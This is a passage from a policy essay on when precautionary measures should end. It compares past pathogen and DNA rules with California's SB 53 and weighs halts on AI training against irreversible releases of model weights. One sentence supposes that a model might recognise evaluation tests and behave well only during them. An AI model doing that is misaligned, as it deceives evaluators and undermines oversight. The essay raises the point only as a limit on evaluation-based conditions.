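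The suspensions last until funding agencies have issued guidance and set up the review system. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives the agencies 120 days for the guidance in one clause and 180 in another. The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years, taking account of new risks and problems in carrying it out. The policy doesn't mention any finding that would lift the ban, so a scientist who thinks the ban is a mistake can't know what to prove.

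### Conditions for ending a measure

These cases suggest four rules for a measure based on a contested warning. The measure should state what evidence would justify lifting or tightening it. It should name who will judge that evidence, preferably people who neither adopted the measure nor have to obey it. It should set a date for their decision. The government should also pay for research that might settle whether the warning was right, and make sure the measure doesn't block that research.

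California's SB 53, the AI reporting law of 2025, has a review clause, so it makes a convenient test.

| | Swine flu | Recombinant DNA | Pathogen policy of 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that would change it | None stated | None stated at first | None stated | None stated |
| Who reviews it | The officials who proposed it | A standing committee, at first almost all scientists | The White House science office | A state department advises and the legislature decides |
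| Date | None | None at first, later about every three months | At least every four years | By 1 January 2027, then every year |
| Research | Vaccine trials and good monitoring of side effects | Yes, though the rules delayed it | The ban may block some of it | Yearly summaries of reported incidents |

SB 53 does best on the review date, since a yearly review is about right for a field that changes this fast. But in that review, the state's Department of Technology only has to advise whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. It doesn't have to consider whether the reports are useful, or whether the definition of a "critical safety incident" is too narrow. Because of that definition, the law didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in. The legislature can still review the definition, but the law doesn't require it to.

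A better clause might require an independent panel to answer two questions every year: whether the state learned anything important from the reports that the companies hadn't already published, and whether any serious incident came to light that nobody had to report. If the first answer was no for three years running, the reporting duty would lapse. If the second was yes, the definition of a reportable incident would widen within 90 days unless the legislature objected. Opponents and supporters would then know what evidence would end the law or strengthen it. The panel would still have to decide what counts as "important", but that is a much narrower question than whether AI threatens humanity.

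### Halting training and releasing weights

A halt on AI training is technically easy to reverse. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they could restart from the last copy within days. Access to Anthropic's Fable model came back the day after the Commerce Department lifted its order. But lifting a halt would not recover the lost time, or the help a better model would have given sick people in the meantime. A country that stopped alone might also have lost its lead.

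Lifting a long halt could be dangerous too. If researchers kept finding more efficient methods at the pace Epoch AI estimated, halving the computing power needed every eight months, then after two years the same chips could do the work of eight times as many. The first training run after the halt might produce a much bigger jump in ability than anyone had dealt with before. Raising the permitted size in steps and testing the models at each one would be safer, much as NIH moved experiments down its levels.

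A harder problem is that a halt on all training of stronger models would also stop the experiments most likely to show whether those models are dangerous, which is the mistake Fredrickson described. A halt should therefore let some researchers train such models in isolation, despite the risk. It also needs a condition for ending, which could be that outside evaluators correctly predict, before testing a new model, how it will behave in situations its training didn't cover. That would address the gap Pachocki described, though a model that recognised the tests might behave well only during them. Without such a condition, the halt would probably last until a government that disliked it took office, as happened with the rules on pathogen research.

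Nobody can reverse a release of model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week they were on a public file-sharing network. Meta's takedown requests removed some copies, but the model remained available. A government can order websites to stop hosting such files, or companies to stop running them, but it can't remove private copies, and users can train away the safeguards. The danger from any one model may shrink as defences improve, but no regulator controls how fast that happens.

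If the reviewers miss their deadline, a halt on training should normally lapse, because the government can impose it again. A hold on releasing weights shouldn't lapse automatically, since one missed deadline could then lead to a release that can't be undone. But a regulator shouldn't be able to block a release indefinitely by doing nothing. Once the deadline has passed, the developer should be able to go to court to make the regulator either produce its evidence or allow the release.
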